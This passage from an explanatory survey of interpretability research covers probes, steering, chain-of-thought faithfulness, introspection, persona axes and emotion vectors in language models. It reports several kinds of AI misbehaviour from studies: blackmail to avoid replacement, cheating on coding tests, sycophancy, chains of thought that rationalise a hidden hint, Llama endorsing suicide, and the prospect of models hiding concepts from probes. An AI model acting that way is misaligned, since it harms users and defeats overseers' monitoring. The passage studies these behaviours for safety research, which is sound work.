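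*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes a more specific intervention. For each question, the researchers averaged the chain-of-thought activations that led to the correct answer when patched into a direct-answer run (c⁺) and those that didn't (c⁻). They then turned the direct prompt's last activation, in one late layer, to point along

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

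Across 25 tasks, this raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with chain-of-thought reasoning. It raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with chain-of-thought reasoning. The replies averaged 19 tokens, about a tenth as long as the chains of thought.

These figures don't show that the models had solved the problems before writing anything. Building each direction required both the chain of thought and the correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, this may have done little more than select activations that favour the right answer. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was no better than with the direct prompt. Predicting the direction from the direct prompt alone didn't help either. On GSM8K, where guessing is ineffective, the steered models still wrote out short calculations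 of about 39 tokens for Llama and 52 for Qwen.

Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to hidden reasoning. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small Qwen models, given a neutral prompt, behave more like they do with a chain of thought or without one. On GSM8K, both were closer to their behaviour with a chain of thought. Singh and colleagues call this consistent with hidden reasoning but not proof of it. Their one internal measure compared the harm from suppressing apparently important steps with the harm from suppressing other steps. Of the non-zero results, 33 were in the expected direction and 37 in the opposite one.

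In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) came closer to removing written steps altogether. They put meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every problem, so it couldn't contain intermediate results. It gives the model more token positions at which to compute, but no more layers. The extra positions could help with work the model can do in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest possible sequence of steps.

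Filler improved accuracy in many of the 13 models tested, while others gained nothing or did slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Opus 4.6 gained 30 percentage points on the multi-step arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its replies themselves, and they warn that selection effects may have influenced the result. The effect also depended on the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that helped most without worked examples lowered its accuracy when they were included.

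Baherwani and colleagues examined Qwen3-235B's activations on a task that involved counting the variables in a piece of code, where animal names raised accuracy much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Patching activations from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, provided the patch was in the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers. From layer 15 onwards, probes also predicted the correct answer better from the animal names' activations than from the Fibonacci numbers'.

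In this case the model seems to work on the problem at the filler positions, but filler can also help in other ways. On multiplication without worked examples, filler still helped when the researchers blocked its positions from attending to the question or anything else before them. The model could not have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped differently, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention when it answered.

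## Does what the model writes about its reasoning match its activations?

A model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. It can also keep writing out reasoning long after a probe could have predicted its answer from the activations. When a user asks how it reached that answer, it may describe a method that its activations don't show.

### When can a probe predict the final answer?

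Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the likely answer through chains of thought from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. All the questions were multiple-choice with four options. At many points along each chain, the researchers tried to predict which option the model would eventually choose, right or wrong. They did this in three ways:

- They applied an attention probe to the activations up to that point.
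- They cut the chain off, made the model answer immediately, and compared its scores for A, B, C and D.
- They showed the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named the option that the text favoured, or replied "N/A" if it favoured none.

On MMLU-Redux, a benchmark whose questions mostly test recall, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in the chain of thought. Linear probes on a single token's activation reached at most 31.85%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The answer is evidently not available in the same form at every token, so combining tokens helps.

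Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.24%, which they take as evidence that their main probe reads the answer from the activations instead of working it out. But no probe can learn from random labels how to answer new questions, so this control would almost certainly have scored low even if the main probe did work out the answer. The forced answers are better evidence because they show that the model itself could already produce the answer.

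On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the chain, while the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved gradually. The mismatch is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in that model.

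In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU also rose with model size, from 55.38% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.41% at 32 billion. Larger models can probably recall more of the answers immediately.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought show how much the match between text and activations can vary. On a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted an answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted option B, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, the text turned to a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at the same point.

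### What "performative" means

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model's final answer can be decoded from its activations with high confidence but the text doesn't yet reveal it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the company where most of the researchers work, says the term doesn't imply deception. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text only has to be useful to the model.

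The measure also depends on how cautious the monitor is. Its instructions were not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, and "N/A" never matches the final answer. An early gap therefore means that the model has not yet stated a preference in the text, and everything it has written may still be true. On an easy question, a monitor allowed to use its own knowledge could often have predicted the model's answer before reading any of the chain.

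In practice, much of the reasoning text could be cut. The researchers stopped each chain of thought once the probe's confidence passed a threshold (95% for DeepSeek-R1) and used the probe's prediction as the answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
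| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The GPQA test set had only 157 questions, so 100.8% is not a real improvement. The small losses on MMLU suggest the rest of the chain mattered on some questions.

Remarks such as "Wait" and "Aha" seem to reflect some real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains changed course 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 times in the rest. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but this seems too strong, since the steadily confident chains still changed course nearly half as often as the others. Individual remarks also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the prediction. The timing varied with the model, the benchmark and the size of the window the researchers used.

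### Is the answer settled before the chain begins?

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) altered activations in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, whereas Boppana and colleagues altered none. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether some social behaviour is acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

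The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues used the activations at that colon to compute a difference-of-means probe for the model's eventual answer, then tested the probe on 500 new questions per task. The table averages their results over the five models.

| Task | Gain in accuracy from the chain of thought | AUROC of the probe before the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
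| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sport | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

The probe predicted the answer most accurately on tasks where writing out the reasoning helped least. It did worst on logical deduction, the task that most clearly requires step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer by adding multiples of the probe's direction to the activations at every position after the prompt. This changed more answers than adding random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction. The share of answers changed by the random vectors levelled off at around 50%, as one would expect if a strong enough disturbance makes a model guess.

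The steered chains of thought contained two kinds of error. In one chain, the model supported its new answer with a false premise, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues argue that the second kind of error is evidence against the idea that steering works only by changing the reasoning, because the answer changed without support from the reasoning.

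This is a causal test of the direction, but it does not show that the model's answer was fixed in advance. The steering continued through the tokens of the final answer, so it could have changed the answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. They also doubt that the direction encodes "my answer is yes". It more likely represents a general concept such as "implausible", from which the answer follows. In the one reasoning model they tried, probes could predict the answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

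### Why the later text can still matter

Cox and colleagues also edited the chains of thought, using 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task. Replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Replacing it with a chain containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers to the anachronism questions in every model.

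The anachronism task is one of the two on which the early probe was almost perfect. The models barely needed the chain of thought to answer these questions, but they relied on it when it was there. So an answer can be decodable before the chain of thought begins and still depend on what it contains.

This could happen because the early answer is provisional and the text serves to check it, as in the Python example. On the sport questions, the chain raised accuracy in every model even though the early probe predicted the final answers well. Or the model may have two routes to the same answer, one from the question and one from the text. Removing the text would then change little, just as removing one attention head changes little when a backup head takes over. To show that the model doesn't use a stretch of reasoning, a researcher would have to change its content, or the activations at its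 positions, and find that the answer stays the same.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, ran a test of this kind on arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model was shown three worked examples that copied out each equation, filled in the known values and wrote the result. The researchers used 10,000 problems to train a separate linear probe for each combination of variable, layer and token position.

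Before the chain of thought began, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B found the value of A only 17.9% of the time and the value of B, which takes a single addition, 50.5% of the time. During the chain, accuracy for both rose to at least 97%, a few tokens before the number appeared in the text. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. When Kudo and colleagues added an equation irrelevant to the answer, the probes found its value at most 44% of the time, so the model may not compute values that don't affect the answer.

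They then patched in activations from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the chain often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while patching the original question had little effect. The answer depended mainly on the most recent equations that stated the values it needed.

This is causal evidence that the model uses its written steps. But the researchers kept the chain's text fixed while they patched, so the experiment doesn't test whether activations at the question help determine what the model writes in the chain. They treat that as a separate problem.

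The results seem to contradict those of Cox and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Kudo and colleagues point out that someone could answer the sport questions from general knowledge, and that the early probes also performed poorly on logical deduction, which resembles their arithmetic. The model matters too. Claude Opus 4.5, which can do multi-step arithmetic without writing out the steps, may well represent the answer to these small problems before it starts writing its reasoning.

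### Does the chain hide a hint?

A chain of thought can also mislead by omission. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply that seemed to come from the model, or a tag in the prompt labelled as the correct choice. They called the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it chose that option both with and without the hint. They excluded chains that mentioned the hint.

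The two runs differ only in the hint, so comparing them tests the hint's causal effect. In the motivated cases, the hint changed the answer, but the chain contained other reasons for it. The experiments on activations tested only prediction. A nonlinear probe on the last activation before the chain distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUROC of 0.65–0.82. On the narrower task of distinguishing motivated from aligned cases, this early probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which read the entire chain. A probe at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5 nano, though a larger monitor might narrow the gap.

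The probe could succeed without detecting a plan to rationalise. A case can count as motivated only if the model would have chosen a different option without the hint, so the probe may instead be detecting, from activations at the end of the prompt, that the hint conflicts with the model's own preference or that this preference is weak.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the hinted option at different points in the chain of thought. In Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions with an expert's opinion, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the beginning, fell towards the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose back to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it nears its answer. But the probes could also identify the hint with high accuracy at the end of chains whose final answer ignored it, so high accuracy there doesn't show that the model uses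 the hint. Low accuracy in the middle doesn't prove that the hint is unavailable, since later tokens can still attend to it in the prompt.

### Following a prediction along the chain

The same approach can predict the character of a reply. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, studied seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On two sets of potentially harmful requests, 3–12% of the chains of thought looked safe but preceded a harmful reply. The researchers trained probes on activations from the prompt and the chain to predict harmful replies. To follow the prediction over time, they kept the highest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal vector z:

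z_t = max(z_1, …, z_t)

As in the study by Boppana and colleagues, probes needed to combine information across tokens to work well. Probes that took the maximum over tokens had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for probes that read only the last token. The last-token probes' output changed by an average of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, from one token to the next. Even the probes that combined tokens caught only about 40% of the cases where a safe-looking chain of thought led to a harmful reply, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

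Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the shape of the probe's trajectory, including its trend, volatility and final level. They tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. The second classifier raised AUROC by an average of 0.217 in the 34 combinations where the basic probe scored below 0.70. Some of this improvement may be easy to get. One basic probe had an AUROC of 0.307 on an unfamiliar dataset, and reversing its predictions would have given 0.693.

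Predictions of harmful replies improved gradually as the chain went on, whereas predictions of mathematical errors were almost as good after the first 5% of the chain as at the end. The classifier may have picked up how difficult the problem was for the model, so its early accuracy doesn't show that the model had already settled on an answer. Sun, Dong and colleagues found in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* that activations follow similar paths in the early steps of correct and incorrect solutions and diverge systematically in the late ones. This fits better with the idea that the later steps help decide the outcome. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their experiments can't settle when the outcome is decided.

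### How Claude explains addition

The mismatch can be even clearer when researchers directly ask a model to explain its reasoning. In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph showed two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other determined that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining these results gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had worked out the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

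Claude probably learned to add because adding helped it predict text, and learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of the written method. Explaining that method correctly doesn't require any access to the features Claude uses to add. Scientific American quotes Jack Lindsey, who led the study, as saying that people may not know how they do mental arithmetic either.

The explanation would be good if Claude had written out the sum step by step. A model's description of how it reached an answer can therefore be true when it writes out its reasoning but false when it answers immediately.

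### Can a model detect a planted concept?

Researchers usually cannot check a model's self-report directly, because nobody knows what the correct report would be. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem with concept injection, a form of steering. Lindsey added the vector for a known concept to the model's activations, told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. The prompt gave no clue to the concept.

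Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports that Claude Opus detected about one injection in five and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best among the models that Lindsey tested, but the ranking of the others followed no simple pattern and depended on post-training. According to VentureBeat, some "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to assist without the usual refusals, often reported injected thoughts when there were none. When injections were strong, the injected concept took over the model's reply.

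The false-alarm rate matters because the result that needs explaining is that the model says something unusual is present before it names the concept. Naming the concept is less surprising, since adding a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. Researchers can check only the claim that there was an injection and the name of the concept. VentureBeat reports that many of the other details in Claude's descriptions were probably invented.

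Lindsey also tested whether models can tell their own words from words that someone else has put into their reply. When asked about an out-of-place word, models often said they had not intended it. They were more likely to accept it as intended if Lindsey had injected the matching concept into their activations before that word. The text was the same in both cases, so their answers depended on earlier activations as well as on the text.

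A model's denial can also be wrong. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied in its replies that anything had happened, but the logit lens showed signs of detection in the residual stream, and these signs weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work in AI systems, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

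Kulveit also measured how much the model's response revealed about which of nine concepts had been injected. When the prompt included the information, this rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Identifying the concept every time would take log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely, so the response helped identify the concept but left most of the uncertainty.

### How far do these reports count as introspection?

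Researchers have no agreed standard for introspection. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that introspection is hard to define precisely even in humans, and that some scholars consider human introspection an elaborate illusion. At a minimum, a language model's report would have to depend on the internal state it describes, and the model couldn't simply infer that state from the text.

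In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent self-knowledge. Models have also learned to deny having mental states, so a "no" may reflect the assistant's trained character rather than a failure to detect anything. Shiller accepts that the most capable closed models may be different, but argues that researchers with access to them now have to show that they are.

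Even a report that meets the minimal requirement can mislead. In the line-length experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a J-space swap changed the line length that Claude reported but not where it broke its lines, so a different internal state must have controlled the line breaks. If the same is true of other tasks, a model could describe the contents of its J-space correctly and still be wrong about how it does something. Claude's account of how it adds might be an example, though it could equally be a textbook explanation unconnected to its activations.

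### Can a model control its activations on request?

Lindsey also asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or while not thinking about it. The activations matched the vector for that concept more closely when the instruction was to think about it than when it was not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the concept had a similar effect. But the match was closer than normal even when Lindsey told the model not to think about the concept, presumably because the instruction had to mention it.

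The citrus-fruit experiment with the J-lens showed the same ability, which makes it harder to read a model's reasoning from its activations. Someone who saw "orange" in the lens without knowing about the instruction might look for a nonexistent link between oranges and the sentence Claude was copying. A concept can be present because the answer depends on it, because the prompt mentions it, or because the model is following an instruction to keep it in mind. Only an intervention, such as removing the concept and checking whether the answer changes, can tell these cases apart.

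A model that can control its activations might also be able to hide a concept from a probe. Experiments so far suggest that telling a model to avoid a concept only partly reduces the concept's presence in its activations, but they used harmless concepts and models that had not been trained in evasion. Anyone who relies on a probe could test this by naming the concept the probe detects, asking the model to suppress it, and measuring how far detection falls. They would also need to check whether the model's behaviour changes, since it did not in the line-length experiment.

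## How do activations represent the user, the assistant's character and the coming reply?

A base model predicts both sides of a conversation, while a chat model only has to write the assistant's side. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that post-training therefore frees the activations at the user's words from predicting what the user will say next, so they can start preparing the assistant's response. To test this, the researchers applied the J-lens to a production Claude model and its base version.

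In one prompt, a user reports that "all my pain is gone" after taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the chat model's lens listed "safe" and "safely" for the lower dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. The base model's lens listed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both.

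Three small sets of prompts showed the same pattern. In one set of nine, the user mentioned a death in passing while asking a practical question, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Both models replied with sympathy, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked highest in both lenses during the reply. The chat model's lens also ranked these words at or near the top during the user's message, more so than the base model's did.

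Gurnee and colleagues themselves chose the reaction words. In these comparisons, they did not remove the early reactions to see whether the reply changed. The reactions can be decoded at the user's words, but the reply may not depend on their presence there. The base model may also recognise the overdose in a form the lens does not detect.

The chat model's lens also contained apparent reactions to the assistant's own output:

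- **Role-play.** When a system prompt told the model to play one of 40 characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that opens the assistant's turn. They did not when the prompt identified the assistant as Claude, or in the base model.
- **Unwanted choices.** The researchers began the model's answer for it with an option it had previously rejected, on questions such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model argued for the option in 88% of cases. When they began the answer with an obvious error instead, it did so only 3% of the time.
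- **Forbidden thoughts.** The researchers told the model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. "Damn" reached the lens's top five in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model, and never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

"Damn" may express annoyance at failing to suppress the thought, as Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest, or the instruction itself may bring up the word, whether or not the model registers a failure. The concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful suppressions for comparison.

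### Features that only the chat model seems to have

The J-lens comparison relied on lists of words that the researchers expected to find. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024, can compare two models without such lists. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations for the same text. Each feature j has a single strength f_j but two directions, one for each model:

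ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

If training a crosscoder shrinks a feature's direction for the base model to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. However, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original training method makes many features that both models share look chat-only.

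One cause is the penalty on active features, which works as it does in an ordinary SAE. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat activation and 0.1 to the base activation, and the penalty weight λ is 0.4. The loss is lowest when the crosscoder subtracts 0.2 from each contribution, down to a minimum of zero. This leaves 0.8 for the chat model and nothing for the base model, even though the base model weakly represents the concept. The other cause is that the crosscoder can split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same with or without the split.

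Minder and colleagues checked for these errors by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only direction, suitably scaled, could reconstruct the base model's activations. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original method labelled chat-only failed this test. They then switched to a training method called BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features and doesn't penalise their size. Under this limit, splitting a concept uses two places instead of one. Most of the features that this crosscoder labelled chat-only passed the test.

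Many of these features have recognisable meanings. Some are active when the user says something false, leaves out necessary information or asks for a reply of a certain length, and several respond to different grounds for refusal. One responds to questions about personal experience, especially the model's own. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?".

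In a causal test, the researchers added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the added features brought the next-token probabilities to those of the unmodified chat model. Early in the reply, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's features together closed 78% of the gap early in the reply but only 59% over the whole reply, so they miss much of what makes the chat model different.

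About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's tokens, the markers between messages. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The result was at least as close to the chat model as when they added the more chat-specific half of the features. Much of the chat model's behaviour therefore seems to depend on its activations at the template tokens.

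A crosscoder can't show whether post-training created a concept or taught the model to use an existing one in new situations. The main experiments also covered only the middle layer of a small model.

### What the model infers about the user

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations can reveal traits that a conversation implies but doesn't state, such as the user's gender or occupation. They point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their tests too. The tests show that an activation can carry information about such traits, but not that changing a trait inside the model would change the reply.

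During training, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, and "Russian" appeared in them before "vodka" did. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

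Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the languages named in explanations for five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations referred to the language of the coming reply well before the reply began. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA's references to languages were not random.

The guesses came so early, and on such slight evidence, that the researchers suspected someone had translated non-English training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect traces of another language in English text and reply in that language. The researchers later found matching training data.

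The NLA explanations led to a specific and correct prediction about the training data, which is much better support than a plausible reading of the explanations alone. But it doesn't show that the model had a belief about the user. To do well on the faulty data, the model only had to predict that a Russian reply came next, and the NLA may have turned that expectation into a statement about the user's background. Researchers could test for this by weakening the "Russian" representation and checking both the language of the reply and the model's answer to a question about where the user comes from. The model switched languages in all five conversations, so these examples also can't show how often it makes such a guess about the user and still replies in English.

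### The assistant among other characters

A 2025 study of "persona vectors" extracted directions from descriptions of character traits such as sycophancy. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), researchers can use these vectors to monitor and steer a model's traits and to detect changes in character after further training.

Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant's place among all the characters that a model can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in four steps:

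1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model identified the answers that did not play the role, and the researchers discarded them.
3. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
4. They also averaged the activations from the model's ordinary answers, and subtracted the average of the role vectors:

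Assistant Axis = μ_default − average of μ_role

This axis is close to the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie towards the assistant's end, while roles such as ghost and bard lie towards the other end.

Steering showed that the direction affects how the model presents itself. Researchers prompted Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It normally replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba, but when they steered it away from the assistant's end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering away from that end made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant's end significantly reduced harmful replies to prompts that asked the models to play harmful characters. Without steering, these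 prompts produced harmful replies 65–89% of the time.

Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues used the chat models' axis to steer base versions of Gemma and Llama, the base models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training may have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model had already learned to imitate.

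Lu and colleagues also tracked the models' positions on the axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant's end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The researchers call this movement persona drift. The content of the latest user message predicted the model's position fairly well, with an R² of 0.53–0.77, so much of the movement may reflect what the user has just said rather than a gradual slide. However, each message also depends on the conversation before it.

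To limit drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which prevents the activation h from falling below a threshold τ along the axis v:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If h · v is 2, capping adds 3v to h, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is already 6, capping changes nothing. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to the role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss of overall performance on four benchmarks. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the result may be slightly overstated.

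In one simulated conversation, the user became attached to Llama and hinted at suicide, and Llama endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama identified the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

The axis measures how far the model is from its default, and this distance is only loosely related to how the model will behave. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but "demon" leads to more harmful replies. Across all roles, position on the axis had a correlation of only 0.39–0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn. The axis may also partly reflect writing style, since the default answers are sober and many of the roles are theatrical. Each of the three models either was not trained to reason at length or had that mode switched off, so the results may differ for reasoning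 models.

### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar method to emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text, to avoid picking up differences unrelated to emotion.

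The resulting vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. On a version of the Tylenol prompt, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was higher, even though the user said they felt great. This agrees with the J-lens result.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect Claude's choices by having it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64. They gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector on an activity's tokens raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that Claude would pick an activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously picked equally often.

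The researchers then steered Claude in two tests of misconduct. In the first, an assistant learned from company emails that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. In the second, Claude had to write a function to add up a list of numbers and pass tests with an unrealistic speed requirement. It could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data. The table shows how often Claude blackmailed or cheated. Steering strength is a fraction of the average activation's length.

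| Behaviour | Vector | Strength −0.05 | No steering | Strength +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

These figures come from one scenario and one coding task. Across seven coding tasks, increasing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%.

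The "desperate" vector can influence Claude's behaviour without first changing the tone of its text. On the coding task, it made Claude cheat more often with no visible sign of emotion in the transcript. In the blackmail test, Claude's reasoning became frantic, which may have led it to act desperately.

Steering Claude with the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made it more likely to flatter users or agree with them inappropriately, while steering against these vectors made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally disagreed politely, but steering with "loving" at a strength of +0.1 made it call this "a profound gift".

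Bad moods didn't always cause bad behaviour. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. A little "angry" increased it, but a lot made Claude reveal the affair to the whole company, so it no longer had a secret to use as blackmail.

### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. They found that the model uses similar directions to represent the current speaker's emotion, whether that speaker is the user or the assistant. A second set of directions, almost perpendicular to the first, represents the other speaker's emotion. The same division appeared when they replaced the user and assistant with generic characters, so these directions are not specific to the assistant.

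Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe to identify a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The probe did well above chance on new examples of the same kinds of dialogue, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the training data. If the model keeps track of a lasting emotion, it may do so in a nonlinear form, or by using attention to look it up when needed.

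High activation of the "desperate" representation at a token therefore means that desperation is relevant to the text there. The desperation may be the user's, the assistant's or a fictional character's. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for the influence of these representations on behaviour, and do not claim that Claude feels anything. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by the Stanford research group Luo Lab, adds that it is debatable whether the results can teach us anything about emotions in biological brains.

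The vectors can also help predict the coming reply. On eight prompts where the user's mood differed from the one expected of the assistant, the researchers compared emotion readings at the end of the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant", and in the first 20 tokens of the reply. Readings at the colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The model seems to have set much of the reply's tone by the colon. This fits with Minder and colleagues' work, which found many chat-only features on template tokens.

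### Judging a request and refusing it

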